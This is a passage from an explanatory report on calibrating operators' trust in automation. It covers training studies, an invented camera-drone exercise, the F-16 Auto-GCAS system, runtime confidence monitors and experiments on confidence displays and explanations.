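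In eight of the ten scenarios, a software tool recommended either one or three routes for each aircraft. In half of these, its recommendations included the best route for four of the five aircraft. In the other half, they never included the best route, but when the tool recommended only one route, it was always the second or third best.

The tool used one of two algorithms, one of which worked well for eastbound flights and the other for westbound flights. Before each scenario, participants saw which algorithm was in use and which way the aircraft were flying, and they needed both facts to judge whether the tool would be reliable. All of them knew that its reliability would vary, but only eight of the 16 saw three extra slides explaining the pattern and received a reference card.

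The eight trained participants rated the tool's performance at 7.2 out of 10 when it was reliable and 4.0 when it wasn't. The untrained participants rated it at 5.5 and 4.8, and said they relied on it about equally in both cases. Yet after every scenario they had seen the scores of all the routes and which ones the tool had recommended. People apparently learned more about when to rely on the tool from three slides and a card than from feedback on eight scenarios.

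The trained group chose better routes than the other group in the busy scenarios, but the two groups did equally well in the quiet ones. Participants also had to report congested airspace and deal with messages, and each of these side tasks needed 10 responses in the busy scenarios and 4 in the quiet ones. Woroch and colleagues suggest that people with enough time could make up for poor recommendations by checking other routes themselves. A simulator test with a light workload might therefore find no benefit from training that would help a busy crew.

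Participants who had learned about the tool's weaknesses were more willing to use it. They later rated their likelihood of using its suggestions at an average of 6.6 out of 10, compared with 4.8 for the other participants.

The experiment had only eight people in each group and tested many outcomes, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The trained group scored better across all the scenarios with the tool, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Participants also took the test straight after the lesson with the card in front of them, so the results suggest that people can use this kind of information, but not that they would remember it a month later.

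An earlier simulation with air traffic controllers had a less encouraging result. Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, gave the controllers a tool that detected aircraft on course to come too close to each other. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so when certain aircraft departed from their flight plans. One group was briefly trained on this weakness beforehand.

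As intended, the trained controllers trusted the tool less when aircraft left their flight plans, but their overall performance was no better. They were more likely to report real conflicts, but also to see conflicts where there were none, so they had become more willing to report a conflict rather than better at recognising one. They were also more likely in general to accept the tool's judgements without question, which was usually correct.

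A short warning about a tool's weaknesses can lead operators to adjust their trust as conditions change without making them better at the task. A controller who knows that the tool is weak in some situation still needs another way to find the conflicts it misses. Training should therefore teach operators a backup method, such as a manual check, another instrument or flying by hand.

### Explaining why the automation fails

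The luggage-screening experiment suggested that it matters what operators blame for a failure. Explaining why the automation failed could help them identify the right cause. For example, after a drone loses its position over sand, an instructor can explain that the camera had nothing to track.

Explanations can also change trust directly. Oduor, in *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality*, showed people a decision aid's algorithm as text or as a diagram. Both formats affected how much people said they trusted the aid, which in turn affected their performance. But an explanation that changes trust equally in all conditions doesn't help operators tell those conditions apart.

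This may be why one attempt to teach people about a model's limitations had so little effect. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) recruited 418 adults in the UK to assess an AI system that classifies skin lesions. Everyone received an explanation of the system, followed by one of five introductions. One had no examples, and three showed confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or one of each. The fifth added a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction.

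Participants then judged 15 predictions. For each, they saw the system's melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was likely to be, and a map of the parts of the picture that had influenced the prediction. They rated their trust and estimated the prediction's accuracy.

The researchers compared these ratings with six measures of the system's actual performance. On three of the six measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy, calibration differed clearly between people who had received the warning and people who had seen no examples. A general trust questionnaire showed no clear effect after the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident also made no clear difference.

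The warning described a real weakness but gave participants no obvious way to recognise it in the next case. They couldn't see whether a slightly different photograph of the same lesion would have changed the prediction. In the FAA experiment, by contrast, people could tell from two visible facts whether to rely on the tool. Telling operators that a system can be fragile is much less useful than teaching them the visible signs that it is.

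Ventura and colleagues also found that calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising, because participants never learned which predictions were right. This result is weak evidence against learning from experience, but it suggests that practice without feedback achieves little.

Each person saw one of five sets of 15 cases, and the set they saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust was. The introductions explained only about another 3%. The researchers take this as a sign that people noticed how well the system was doing. But someone who rated every case at 70% would be well calibrated on a set where the system was right 70% of the time and badly calibrated on one where it was right 50% of the time. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, so much of the 31% may come from how the researchers measured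 calibration.

### Letting trainees meet failures

A simulator lets trainees see a failure without losing an aircraft, but instructors have to insert some failures deliberately. If the drone fails on 2% of flights over gravel, a trainee who makes 20 such flights has about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing none.

Inserted failures create another problem, because they make the automation look worse than it is. Suppose half of the simulated flights are over gravel and half are over sand, although in service only one flight in five will be over sand. The drone will be right on

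0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 58% = 78%

of training flights, compared with 90% in service. A trainee who remembers only an overall impression will leave with too little trust. One who remembers gravel and sand separately can leave with the right expectation for each, however many flights of each kind the course includes. So instructors should name the condition before every failure or immediately after it, and tell trainees that failures are more common in the course than they will be in service.

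The order in which trainees see the automation succeed and fail also matters. Rittenberg and colleagues found that people who started with an aid that was right half the time kept losing trust in it even as it improved. But a long run of perfect performance at the start could teach trainees to stop checking. A sensible compromise is to show the automation working well a few times, then failing in the same session, then working again under the first condition.

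### Letting trainees explore the limits

Trainees can also look for the limits of the operating envelope themselves. In a simulator, the instructor sets the drone hovering over gravel and lets the trainee reduce the texture in steps while everything else stays the same. Before each step, the trainee predicts whether the drone will hold its position. The trainee then repeats the exercise at a different height, in dimmer light, or with a smudge on the lens, and sees how the limit changes.

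Practising with the automation shows trainees how quickly its performance gets worse near the limit and what the display looks like just before a failure, which a list of conditions can't easily convey. It also shows how conditions combine. A trainee who finds that a smudge barely matters over gravel but causes failures over thin grass will probably remember that better than a sentence in a manual.

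Exploration can make a system seem safer than it is. If the drone fails on 20% of attempts at some level of texture, a trainee who tries five times has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of seeing no failure, and may then place the limit too far out. Instructors should show the full test record afterwards and explain why the official limit leaves a margin. They also need to say which conditions the simulator leaves out, since a trainee can't discover a failure that the programmers didn't include.

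### How test pilots came to trust the F-16's ground-collision system

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an F-16 when it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It is for pilots who are overloaded, disoriented, or unconscious from high acceleration. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues studied 15 experimental test pilots who had flown the system during its 30-year development and had a median of two and a half years' experience with it.

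The system takes over only when 1.5 seconds remain to avoid the ground. Engineers chose this limit after test pilots flew towards terrain and rated the time available by how anxious they felt. Taking over earlier would have caused more unnecessary takeovers, which fighter pilots strongly dislike. The pilots said the system didn't act before they would have pulled up themselves, and this increased their trust that it wouldn't interfere with a mission.

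A pilot with 1.5 seconds left has almost no time to check whether the system is about to do the right thing, and an unconscious pilot cannot check at all. Pilots therefore have to decide how much to rely on the system before they need it. The test flights let them do this by experiencing the limit.

Eleven of the pilots plotted their initial and later trust in the system against what they thought it could do. Most started with too little trust, which rose to slightly below the level that matched the system's perceived capability. They described scepticism as part of their training. Nearly two-thirds said they would be comfortable with automation that does the whole job and then reports what it did to the pilot. Those with the least experience of Auto-GCAS preferred less automation.

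The graph is weaker evidence than measurements made at the time would be, because the pilots were recalling their earlier trust. They also judged the system's capability themselves, so a pilot's ratings could fall on the ideal line even if the pilot had misremembered the trust and misjudged the capability.

Pilots said they trusted the system more, even before they had flown it, because they thought highly of the engineers and managers responsible for it. They also said they would be more likely to trust new technology if another pilot presented it than if a manager or an engineer did. A respected pilot is therefore a good choice of instructor, provided that the pilot explains the system's limits as clearly as its benefits.

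A bad reputation was harder to correct. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that the system didn't work, although none of the aircraft that had crashed had it installed. Some pilots thought they had flown Auto-GCAS when they had flown something else with a similar name. Some people in the Air Force also believed that such crashes "weed out the weak", so a good pilot wouldn't need the system. Several test pilots described the system as useful for their colleagues but didn't mention their own safety, an attitude that could lead to disuse.

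The study also found signs of possible misuse. Three of the 15 pilots said the system would change how pilots fly, and one reported being more comfortable flying lower. The pilots also disagreed about a pair of arrowheads on the display that move together as the aircraft approaches the 1.5-second limit. The arrowheads warn the pilot in time to pull up manually, but a pilot could also use them as a gauge for flying closer to the ground.

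The engineers designed the system so that it would have prevented up to 98% of past accidents of this kind, in which pilots weren't counting on automation to save them. If pilots fly lower because they have the system, the 98% figure doesn't cover those flights. Instructors should therefore present the system as protection against mistakes and incapacity, and tell pilots explicitly that it isn't permission to fly lower. Supporters had promoted it as an improvement in both combat and safety, which may have helped win funding but could make that message harder to get across.

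These accounts come from people who helped develop the system, before ordinary squadrons began using it. Koltai and colleagues presented a version of the study at a 2014 conference and called for further research with operational pilots. Those pilots may trust the system less because they haven't spent years with it, or more because they have never seen its limits.

### A sample exercise

The following exercise for the hypothetical camera drone varies the terrain, the state of the lens and the phase of flight. All its figures are invented. In each scenario, the trainee sees a camera picture, a short description of the mission and the aircraft's records. The number of tracked features stays hidden at first so that the trainee practises anticipating a problem.

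The trainee then answers four questions before seeing what happens:

1. Out of 100 flights like this, on how many would the drone navigate correctly?
2. What could make it fail here?
3. Would you leave it alone apart from routine checks, watch it closely, or fly by hand, or would you not fly at all?
4. What would make you change your mind?

The table shows one trainee's answers to the first and third questions. Any smudge appears during the flight, so the trainee can't clean the lens. In the cruise scenarios, the drone is 40 metres up with nobody below.

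| | Scenario | Tested reliability | Trainee's estimate | Trainee's choice | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gravel, clean lens, cruise | 98% | 95% | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| B | Gravel, clean lens, landing near people | 98% | 80% | Watch closely | Watch closely |
| C | Gravel, smudged lens, cruise | 97% | 75% | Fly by hand | Leave alone |
| D | Thin grass, clean lens, cruise | 95% | 95% | Leave alone | Leave alone |
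| E | Thin grass, smudged lens, cruise | 70% | 95% | Leave alone | Fly by hand |
| F | Smooth sand, clean lens, cruise | 58% | 60% | Fly by hand | Fly by hand |
| G | Smooth sand, clean lens, landing near people | 55% | 55% | Fly by hand | Fly by hand |
| H | Gravel, clean lens, cruise, software updated overnight | No evidence | 95% | Leave alone | Don't fly until testers have checked it |

The trainee chose correctly in B for the wrong reason. The drone is as reliable there as in A, even by the stricter standard for landing, but a failure would do more harm. Someone who confuses higher stakes with lower reliability may later leave the drone alone in a place where it often fails, because nobody is nearby.

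C and E show that the trainee has learned "a smudge is bad" without learning that its effect depends on the ground. D and E look almost the same in the camera picture, and the only clue is a faint blur that doesn't move with the ground. The trainee should see this pair several times, with new pictures each time, to learn to spot the clue rather than memorise particular pictures.

Trainees should learn from A and H to make a habit of reading the version number in the records, because the two look identical and only that number distinguishes them.

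A good course also needs pairs of situations that look different but in which the automation is equally reliable, such as using the same lidar in daylight and in darkness when the air is clear. Without such pairs, trainees may learn to distrust anything unusual.

After the trainee answers, the instructor should show both a simulated flight and the drone's tested reliability, because a single flight can mislead. In E, the drone succeeds 7 times out of 10, so a trainee who wrongly left it alone would usually appear to have been right. Instructors should judge the choice by what the trainee could have known beforehand, and praise a sensible takeover even if the drone would have succeeded without it.

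In the exercise, operators state how much they intend to rely on the automation as well as how reliable they expect it to be, because one may not follow from the other. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 active-duty military aviators performed simulated flying tasks with automation they could switch on. Neither their general tendency to trust technology nor their stated trust in this system predicted how much they used it. They were more likely to switch it on themselves for tasks that kept changing, and more likely to follow a prompt to use it when their workload was high.

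With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest link between trust and use, but its result is still a reason not to judge a course by a trust questionnaire alone. Even when trainees say what they intend to do, they are only predicting their behaviour. Once trainees can answer correctly at a desk, they should fly some of the scenarios in a simulator while handling radio calls and another task, and the instructor should record what they do.

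### How training goes wrong

One dramatic failure can undo much of a course. A trainee who watches the drone crash over smooth sand may forget what the surface was and trust the drone less everywhere. The instructor can limit this loss of trust by stopping to explain the cause, then flying the same drone over gravel to show that it is still reliable there.

Trainees may also learn to rely on clues that won't exist in real operations. In the FAA experiment, people could read the name of the algorithm and the direction of flight before they started, but real conditions rarely come with such labels. If every snow scenario in the simulator takes place in bright sunshine, trainees may learn to recognise glare instead of missing texture, and fail to notice snow at dusk. They may also learn to predict a failure when the instructor goes quiet. Asking them to explain each answer can reveal some of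 these false clues. Testing trainees with recordings from real flights, in places they haven't seen before, is a better check.

People also forget what they learn, especially if they rarely use it. The memory formula in the model by Lebiere and colleagues can illustrate the effect of a refresher. If we leave out the formula's random noise and measure time in days, one training session 100 days ago gives a memory strength of ln(1/√100), or about −2.3. Three sessions 100 days ago would raise the strength to −1.2, while one session then and a refresher 10 days ago would raise it to −0.9. By this estimate, a short refresher just before the first snow would strengthen memory more than two extra sessions in summer.

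The formula comes from a model of remembering past searches, so trainers can't use it to determine how often a particular crew should train. Manual skills need practice as well. An operator who correctly decides to take over but hasn't landed by hand for six months may do worse than the automation would have.

A software update can make a correct lesson wrong. Operators may keep relying on the drone's automation where it no longer works, or keep flying by hand where the automation now works well. Trainers should therefore label every lesson and scenario with the software version it describes. When the version changes, operators need a short notice listing which lessons still apply, which have changed, and which nobody has checked yet.

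When a new version changes the conditions in which the automation is reliable, a notice may not be enough, because operators have many memories of the old version and none of the new one. They need to practise with the new version in the conditions where its reliability has changed, even if it has improved. For example, if testers find that the drone can now navigate over smooth sand, operators who have spent years taking over there should get to watch it succeed before anyone expects them to let it navigate on its own.

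## Detecting a change in flight and telling the operator

Training helps operators with changes they can see or look up. But a busy operator may miss snow ahead, and nobody at the controls can see a sensor drifting. The automation can help by monitoring itself and its surroundings in flight. A monitor must detect the change, software must estimate how the change affects reliability, a rule must determine whether the operator needs to know, and a display or sound must present the information in a form that leads to the right action.

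If each of the four steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the operator gets a useful warning 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Improving one step to 99% raises this only to 72%.

### Where a warning can come from

A runtime monitor is software that checks a system while it is working. It can use several kinds of evidence, shown here for the camera drone.

| Source | What it checks | Example | What it can miss |
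|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor-health check | Whether the sensor works normally | Pictures arrive late | A healthy camera with nothing to track |
| Envelope test | Whether conditions match those in the tests | Fewer than 60 tracked features | A condition that nobody thought to measure |
| System confidence | The automation's own chance of success | 70% chance of holding position | A fault that also distorts the estimate |
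| Independent assessor | The same chance, from separate software or data | Results of past flights over similar ground | Any error that it shares with the main system |

A sensor-health check would find nothing wrong over fresh snow, because the camera is working properly. An envelope test would catch the missing visual features, but it would only show that the drone has entered conditions the evidence doesn't cover, not how badly it will perform there. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) similarly argues that monitors of a robot's health or design assumptions can detect degradation but don't predict whether it will affect the task.

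System confidence is the automation's running estimate of how likely it is to be right or succeed. It is a more direct answer to the operator's question, and it can combine several small problems into one figure.

*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) presents a display for a pilot whose aircraft flies itself in a dogfight. A third-party assessor estimates the automation's chance of winning from its earlier performance in similar situations. This is much like looking up a row in a table of conditional reliability, and it has the same weakness when no earlier situation is similar.

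### Reassessing the chance of success during a task

An aircraft can report its confidence before takeoff, when the operator still has time to change the plan. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested such reports online with people who could either steer a simulated robot or let it navigate. The reports brought people's trust closer to the robot's real ability and improved their performance, but only slightly raised the trust they stated.

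*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) describes a similarly small rise in trust among people supervising a simulated delivery robot, and takes it as a sign that the reports gave them reasonable expectations for a difficult task. The small rise could also mean that people paid little attention to the reports.

A report from before takeoff goes out of date when conditions change. Recalculating it constantly can waste computing power, so the algorithm in the 2023 paper by Conlon and colleagues does so only after a surprise:

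1. Before the task, the robot simulates it and stores the range of readings to expect at each moment. It also calculates its confidence of reaching a set target and reports this to the operator.
2. During the task, it compares each reading with the prediction for that moment and calculates a surprise index, the total probability of all readings less likely than the one observed. An index near 0 means a very surprising reading, and 1 means no surprise at all.
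3. If the index falls to a set threshold, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its current state and reports its new confidence.

Suppose the camera drone's software predicts about 200 tracked features, with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of 30. If the camera finds only 140, the surprise index is about 0.046, just below the 0.05 threshold for a new assessment. Finding 260 would give the same index, because the index measures how unexpected a result is, not whether it is good or bad.

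Conlon and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated robot that had to carry cargo to one of three places while avoiding craters and patches of dust. Each method made 100 attempts in each environment. When the obstacles stayed where the robot's map showed them, reassessing during the trip made no difference. When they moved without warning, the robot that reassessed made significantly more deliveries than one that assessed its chances only at the start. In another test, the robot's confidence fell as obstacles appeared and rose as they disappeared.

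The test was favourable because the robot's model matched the simulated world exactly, apart from the new positions of the obstacles, and the robot could see obstacles before it reached them. The robot chose its own destination, so the experiment doesn't show whether an operator would make better decisions with the reports.

### Turning a reading into an estimate of reliability

A low feature count is useful only if someone knows how it affects navigation. Testers can group past flights by the monitor's reading and record how often the drone succeeded in each group. They have to do this separately for each condition, because a system's confidence, like an operator's trust, can be right on average but wrong in every condition. If software always reports 90% confidence, that figure may be accurate overall but too low over gravel and far too high over snow.

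The estimate also has to cover the rest of the task. *Can you do this?* (2020), on robots that answer questions about their own abilities, recommends combining the record so far with the expected performance on the remaining tasks. Suppose a survey drone has flown eight of its ten legs without trouble, but the last two cross snow, so its record on the first eight is weak evidence of how it will do. If it completes each snowy leg 58% of the time, it has only a 34% chance of completing both.

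Where testers have no evidence, the display should show "untested conditions" instead of a number.

### Why confidence can stay high during a fault

Confidence software often uses the same sensors and assumptions as the automation it assesses, so one fault can corrupt both. Suppose the camera drone is hovering low over a pond covered in drifting leaves. The camera detects many features moving together, so the software calculates that the drone is moving steadily and rates the measurement as excellent. The drone was actually still until the software started correcting for this false movement. The number of features and the agreement between them are normally good checks on the position, but here both checks pass because there are many leaves and they drift together.

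Simulating the task doesn't solve this problem. If the model assumes that the ground is always still, the simulated flights will succeed, and readings that match the faulty model won't seem unusual. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) says that a robot's trust in itself is useful only if it accurately reflects how well the robot's models, data and assumptions fit the task. During a fault, that fit is in doubt. When Amazon's two MK30 drones registered a landing in mid-air, a check based on the same faulty altitude reading would probably have confirmed it.

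Some arithmetic shows why a better check may not help. Suppose the automation makes 1,000 errors and a check catches 95% of them, so 50 get through. Now suppose that 200 of the errors also corrupt the check, which catches none of these. The number that gets through rises to

200 + 0.05 × 800 = 240.

Improving the check to catch 99% of the other errors would still leave 208 undetected. A second check that works differently could catch many of the 200, even if it is less accurate overall. For the drone over the pond, the second check could be a comparison with its satellite position.

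Two independent estimates will sometimes disagree. If the drone's own confidence is 95% and the assessor's is 25%, the average of 60% may be wrong whichever estimate is right. Showing the disagreement and using the lower figure is safer until someone finds the cause. In a simulator study, 15 two-person airline-style crews saw the weather on an onboard system and on a display of ground radar data. When the two sources disagreed, the crews reacted in complex ways but trusted the onboard system more.

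Taylor found it difficult to calculate the chance of winning a dogfight, and concluded that the estimate has to be reliable to be useful. His slides suggest that the estimate should probably combine the automation's self-assessment with a third party's assessment.

### Deciding whether the operator needs to know

The operator needs to know about a change if it alters what they should do. A small fall in reliability may matter just before landing but not high above an empty field, so the monitor should use the limits for the current phase of flight, taken from the same rules the operator uses.

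A surprising reading shouldn't automatically produce an alert. With a surprise threshold of 0.05, about 5% of normal readings will count as surprising even if the model is perfect. A monitor that makes one independent check a second would therefore react about 30 times in a ten-minute flight. Running a new simulation each time only takes some computing power, but if the monitor sounds an alarm each time, the operator will soon start ignoring the alarms.

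In a 2022 MIT master's thesis, *Situational Cueing for Trust Calibration in Automated Systems*, Forsey-Smerek tested messages that appear only when a change in the environment or type of task significantly affects how much people should trust the automation. The 64 participants generally found these "situational trust cues" helpful but not required, and less useful when they appeared too often. Participants' mistaken ideas about the automation and their individual biases also affected how well their trust matched its ability.

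Problems with the way the experiment was run prevented a firm conclusion about whether the cues improved that match. The thesis is therefore better evidence for limiting the number of cues than for using them at all. (Other systems respond to the operator as well as to the situation. *CRiDiT* (2026), for example, issues a warning when its estimates of a person's trust and of the system's trustworthiness move too far apart.)

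A warning also has to arrive early enough for the operator to act. Suppose the drone flies at 8 metres a second. If the monitor needs 2 seconds to confirm a change, and the operator needs 4 to notice and understand the alert and another 6 to take over safely, the drone will travel 96 metres. A camera that can recognise snow only 50 metres ahead would warn too late. At 4 metres a second, the drone would travel 48 metres, so slowing down makes the same monitor useful. If no practical speed leaves enough time, the automation needs its own safe response, or the operator has to avoid the area from the start.

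Confidence can also change too fast to read. The automation in Taylor's dogfight reassessed the situation constantly, often several times within a second, and he concluded that the display must slow the changes enough for people to perceive them. The delta rule, which describes how trust changes with experience, can also slow the display by moving the displayed value only part of the way towards each new estimate. With ten estimates a second and a rate of 0.05, random fluctuations of 10 points shrink to about 1.6. But if the true value suddenly falls from 75% to 25%, the display still shows 55% a second later and 36% after three seconds. That delay may be acceptable in cruise but dangerous just before landing. Designers can damp small changes and show large drops immediately, or base the alert on the undamped estimate.

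### What updated confidence did for pilots in icing conditions

The best evidence that pilots benefit from seeing updates on an automated aid's confidence comes from *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006). Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. The aid used a neural network, a program that learns from examples. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence.

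The pilots who saw updated confidence information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This may be the most useful result, because an operator who follows bad advice can still recover if something prompts them to reconsider. The display showed both the current confidence level and how it had changed over time, so the experiment can't separate the benefits of the two.

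In a related experiment, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display, which gave information about the icing, and nine had a command display, which gave instructions for responding to it. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice, but when the information was wrong, they did worse than those with no aid. The harm was particularly large with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

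Du and colleagues reviewed several other studies that told people how likely the automation was to be right, and the results were mixed. In one, showing people the probability that an alert was right improved their reliance on a system for telling friend from foe. In another, people who supervised four drones used a better strategy when they knew how often the drones identified targets correctly. But telling people that an automated monitor caught "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%" of faults had no clear benefit.

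This is partly because some figures are easier to use than others, as Du and colleagues' own experiment showed. A figure that stays the same for a whole session also can't show which cases to doubt. But varying it from case to case isn't always enough. In a sonar task from the same review, rings on the display showed how likely each return was to be a target, yet people became no better overall at telling targets from noise. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that when people answered questions with AI help, the AI's confidence didn't strongly predict whether they switched. How much that confidence influenced them depended a good deal on the quality of the explanation.

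### When the displayed confidence is wrong

People can learn to correct for a confidence figure that is consistently too high or too low. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people brief animations of coloured dots. An AI then named the most common colour and gave its confidence, and participants judged whether it was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could do well only by learning what the confidence figures meant. The AI was right half the time, and participants learned after each of the 50 trials whether it had been right.

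| Displayed confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

In the reversed condition, where higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44% of participants failed to meet Li and Steyvers' standard for having learned, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions.

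Li and Steyvers describe the learning with the equation

ln(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)),

where *c* is the displayed confidence and *v* is how likely the participant thinks the AI is to be right. The value of *b* represents general trust in the AI, and *w* represents how strongly the participant responds to its confidence. At the start, the averages were about 0.60 for *b* and 0.69 for *w*. With these values, a displayed 50% is treated as about 65%, and a displayed 90% as about 89%. People can correct a figure that is always too high by lowering *b*, but a reversed figure requires a negative *w*. In those who failed to learn this, *w* ended near zero, so they had in effect stopped using the figure.

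Such learning would be much harder for a drone operator, who sees few failures and rarely gets immediate feedback. If a fault makes the confidence figure misleading only over ponds, the figure still means what it usually does everywhere else, so the operator would learn from ordinary flights to trust it.

In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) used a more realistic setting to test a confidence score that was sometimes misleading. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences from an F-16 simulator. In each of four missions, the aircraft combined their sensor data into a confidence score for each of five possible targets. A score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could check the data from each aircraft separately, and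 after each decision they received a report on whether they had been right.

Participants could rate their trust from 1 to 5 on a cockpit tablet whenever they liked, and the scale blinked if they hadn't used it for 45 seconds. Scielzo and Lin gave more weight to ratings made soon after a report. Weighted trust averaged 3.82 in the two missions where the recommendations were good or started well, and 2.37 in the two where they were bad or started badly. Participants also followed more recommendations and identified targets more accurately in the better missions.

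These ratings correlated moderately with a trust questionnaire completed after each mission (0.59), but not significantly with performance. The questionnaire scores did correlate significantly with performance, at 0.41 for accuracy and 0.48 for following recommendations. A rating that is easy to collect in flight may therefore be a poor guide to what an operator will do.

Scielzo and Lin conclude that the accuracy of the first recommendations anchored trust, and that later changes within a mission didn't significantly alter it. The evidence is weak. They compared whole missions, not ratings before and after the change. According to the paper's text, the mission that started well had three good recommendations followed by two bad ones, while the one that started badly had three bad followed by two good. Someone who gave all five equal weight would also trust the system more in the mission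 that started well. The paper's table gives a different schedule for two of the four missions.

Participants received the correct answer after every decision, so their lower trust doesn't show that they could recognise a misleading score beforehand. Both researchers work for CAE, a company that sells military training and funded the study.

### Numbers and explanations that reduce checking

A displayed probability can also change how much operators check. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues studied a NASA planner that recommends where to land when an aircraft can't reach its destination. Twelve airline pilots worked through six scenarios under time pressure, diverting six aircraft in each. The planner gave a recommendation alone, a recommendation with the probability of landing at the first attempt, or both with the reasons for the recommendation.

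Pilots checked the weather or the approach chart behind the recommendation 62% to 65% of the time when they saw only the recommendation. When they also saw the chance of success, they did so 28% to 44% of the time, whether or not they were shown the reasons too. How often they looked at other options depended on the risk.

| Best available option | Recommendation only | With chance of success | With chance and reasons |
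|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk (80–100% chance) | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High risk (40–65% chance) | 73% | 76% | 78% |

Pilots seemed to accept a high-risk estimate but still searched for a better option. Sadler and colleagues find this puzzling, but the search was reasonable. If the recommended runway offers a 95% chance of success, another can improve on it by at most 5 points, but if it offers 55%, the gain could be up to 45. The planner had already found the best option by its own calculations, but pilots had no proof of that.

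Trust was highest when pilots saw the reasons, although the reasons hardly affected how much they checked. According to the abstract, agreement with the planner also rose with the amount of information, but this increase wasn't statistically significant. The paper is also inconsistent about whether agreement rose or fell with risk. The experiment didn't include deliberately wrong estimates, so it can't show whether pilots who checked less would have missed a bad one.

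In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with some knowledge of AI to review 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The detector was right on 14 and wrong on 6, and the researchers chose cases in which the detector's confidence did not indicate whether it was right. One group saw only its verdict, another could explore explanations on a dashboard, and a third could ask a chatbot for the same underlying information.

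| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the detector | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the detector was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Made the correct decision | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation improved decisions overall, but the chatbot group did barely better than if they had accepted every verdict, which would have been right on 14 of the 20 alerts (70%). Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's fluent answers made the detector's advice easier to accept without checking the evidence. Their tests show differences among the three groups as a whole, not specifically between the chatbot and the dashboard. Participants were reviewing past incidents, so the study doesn't show how a pilot would use a chatbot in flight.

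### Choosing what the operator sees and hears

A continuous display lets operators notice a trend and plan ahead, but they can't watch it all the time. An alert can reach them while they are busy, but alerts for every small change become annoying. For most aircraft, it makes sense to use a quiet continuous display, with an alert only when the best action changes. Pilots found Taylor's indicator of whether the aircraft was attacking or defending useful, but some wanted to see it only when they were defending. The display also needs to show that the monitor is working, because operators could mistake the silence of a broken monitor for a sign that nothing is wrong.

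Numbers are useful if the operator has time to compare options and the estimate is good enough to justify a number. A display that changes from 73% to 74% implies more precision than ten test flights can provide. Du and colleagues mention earlier findings that people reason more accurately with counts than with percentages, so "about 7 in 10 flights like this succeed" may be better than "70%". A category such as "watch closely" is faster to use in flight if each category matches a different action. The limits between categories, like the feature limits for taking over, need a gap so the display doesn't flicker.

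An alert should usually give the consequence before the cause. An operator can judge the danger better from "Position may drift by 10 metres" than from "45 features". The cause is worth adding briefly because it helps the operator judge how long the problem may last and whether it affects other functions or drones. Longer explanations may add little. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a survey in which explaining individual predictions did not noticeably affect how well people's trust matched an AI's performance. The reasons given in the NASA planner also barely changed what pilots checked.

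Whether to recommend an action depends on how often the recommendation will be right. Suppose pilots who see only the aircraft's status choose the right action 90% of the time, while pilots who receive a command always follow it. If all mistakes are equally serious, the command is better only if it is right more than 90% of the time. It has to be that accurate in the conditions that trigger the alert, where there is often less evidence than in ordinary flight. When the operator has only seconds to respond, a well-tested command may still be best, because status information takes time to interpret.

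The table below applies these choices to the hypothetical camera drone.

| Situation | Continuous display | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Gravel, plenty of features | "Navigation good" | None |
| Smudged lens over gravel | "Camera partly blocked" | None, unless the route crosses thinner texture |
| Smooth sand ahead | "Navigation poor in 20 seconds" | "Position may drift over sand. Take over or turn back." |
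| Satellite and camera positions disagree | "Position uncertain" | "Position sources disagree. Check a landmark." |
| First flight over ice | "Untested conditions" | "No test results over ice. Turn back by hand." |
| Low hover over drifting leaves, no satellite signal | "Navigation good" | None |

In the last row, the display is wrong because no monitor detected the problem. Until engineers add a check that works despite the moving leaves, the operator needs a rule against hovering low over moving surfaces, whatever the display shows.

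## Checking whether reliance follows conditions, and correcting it

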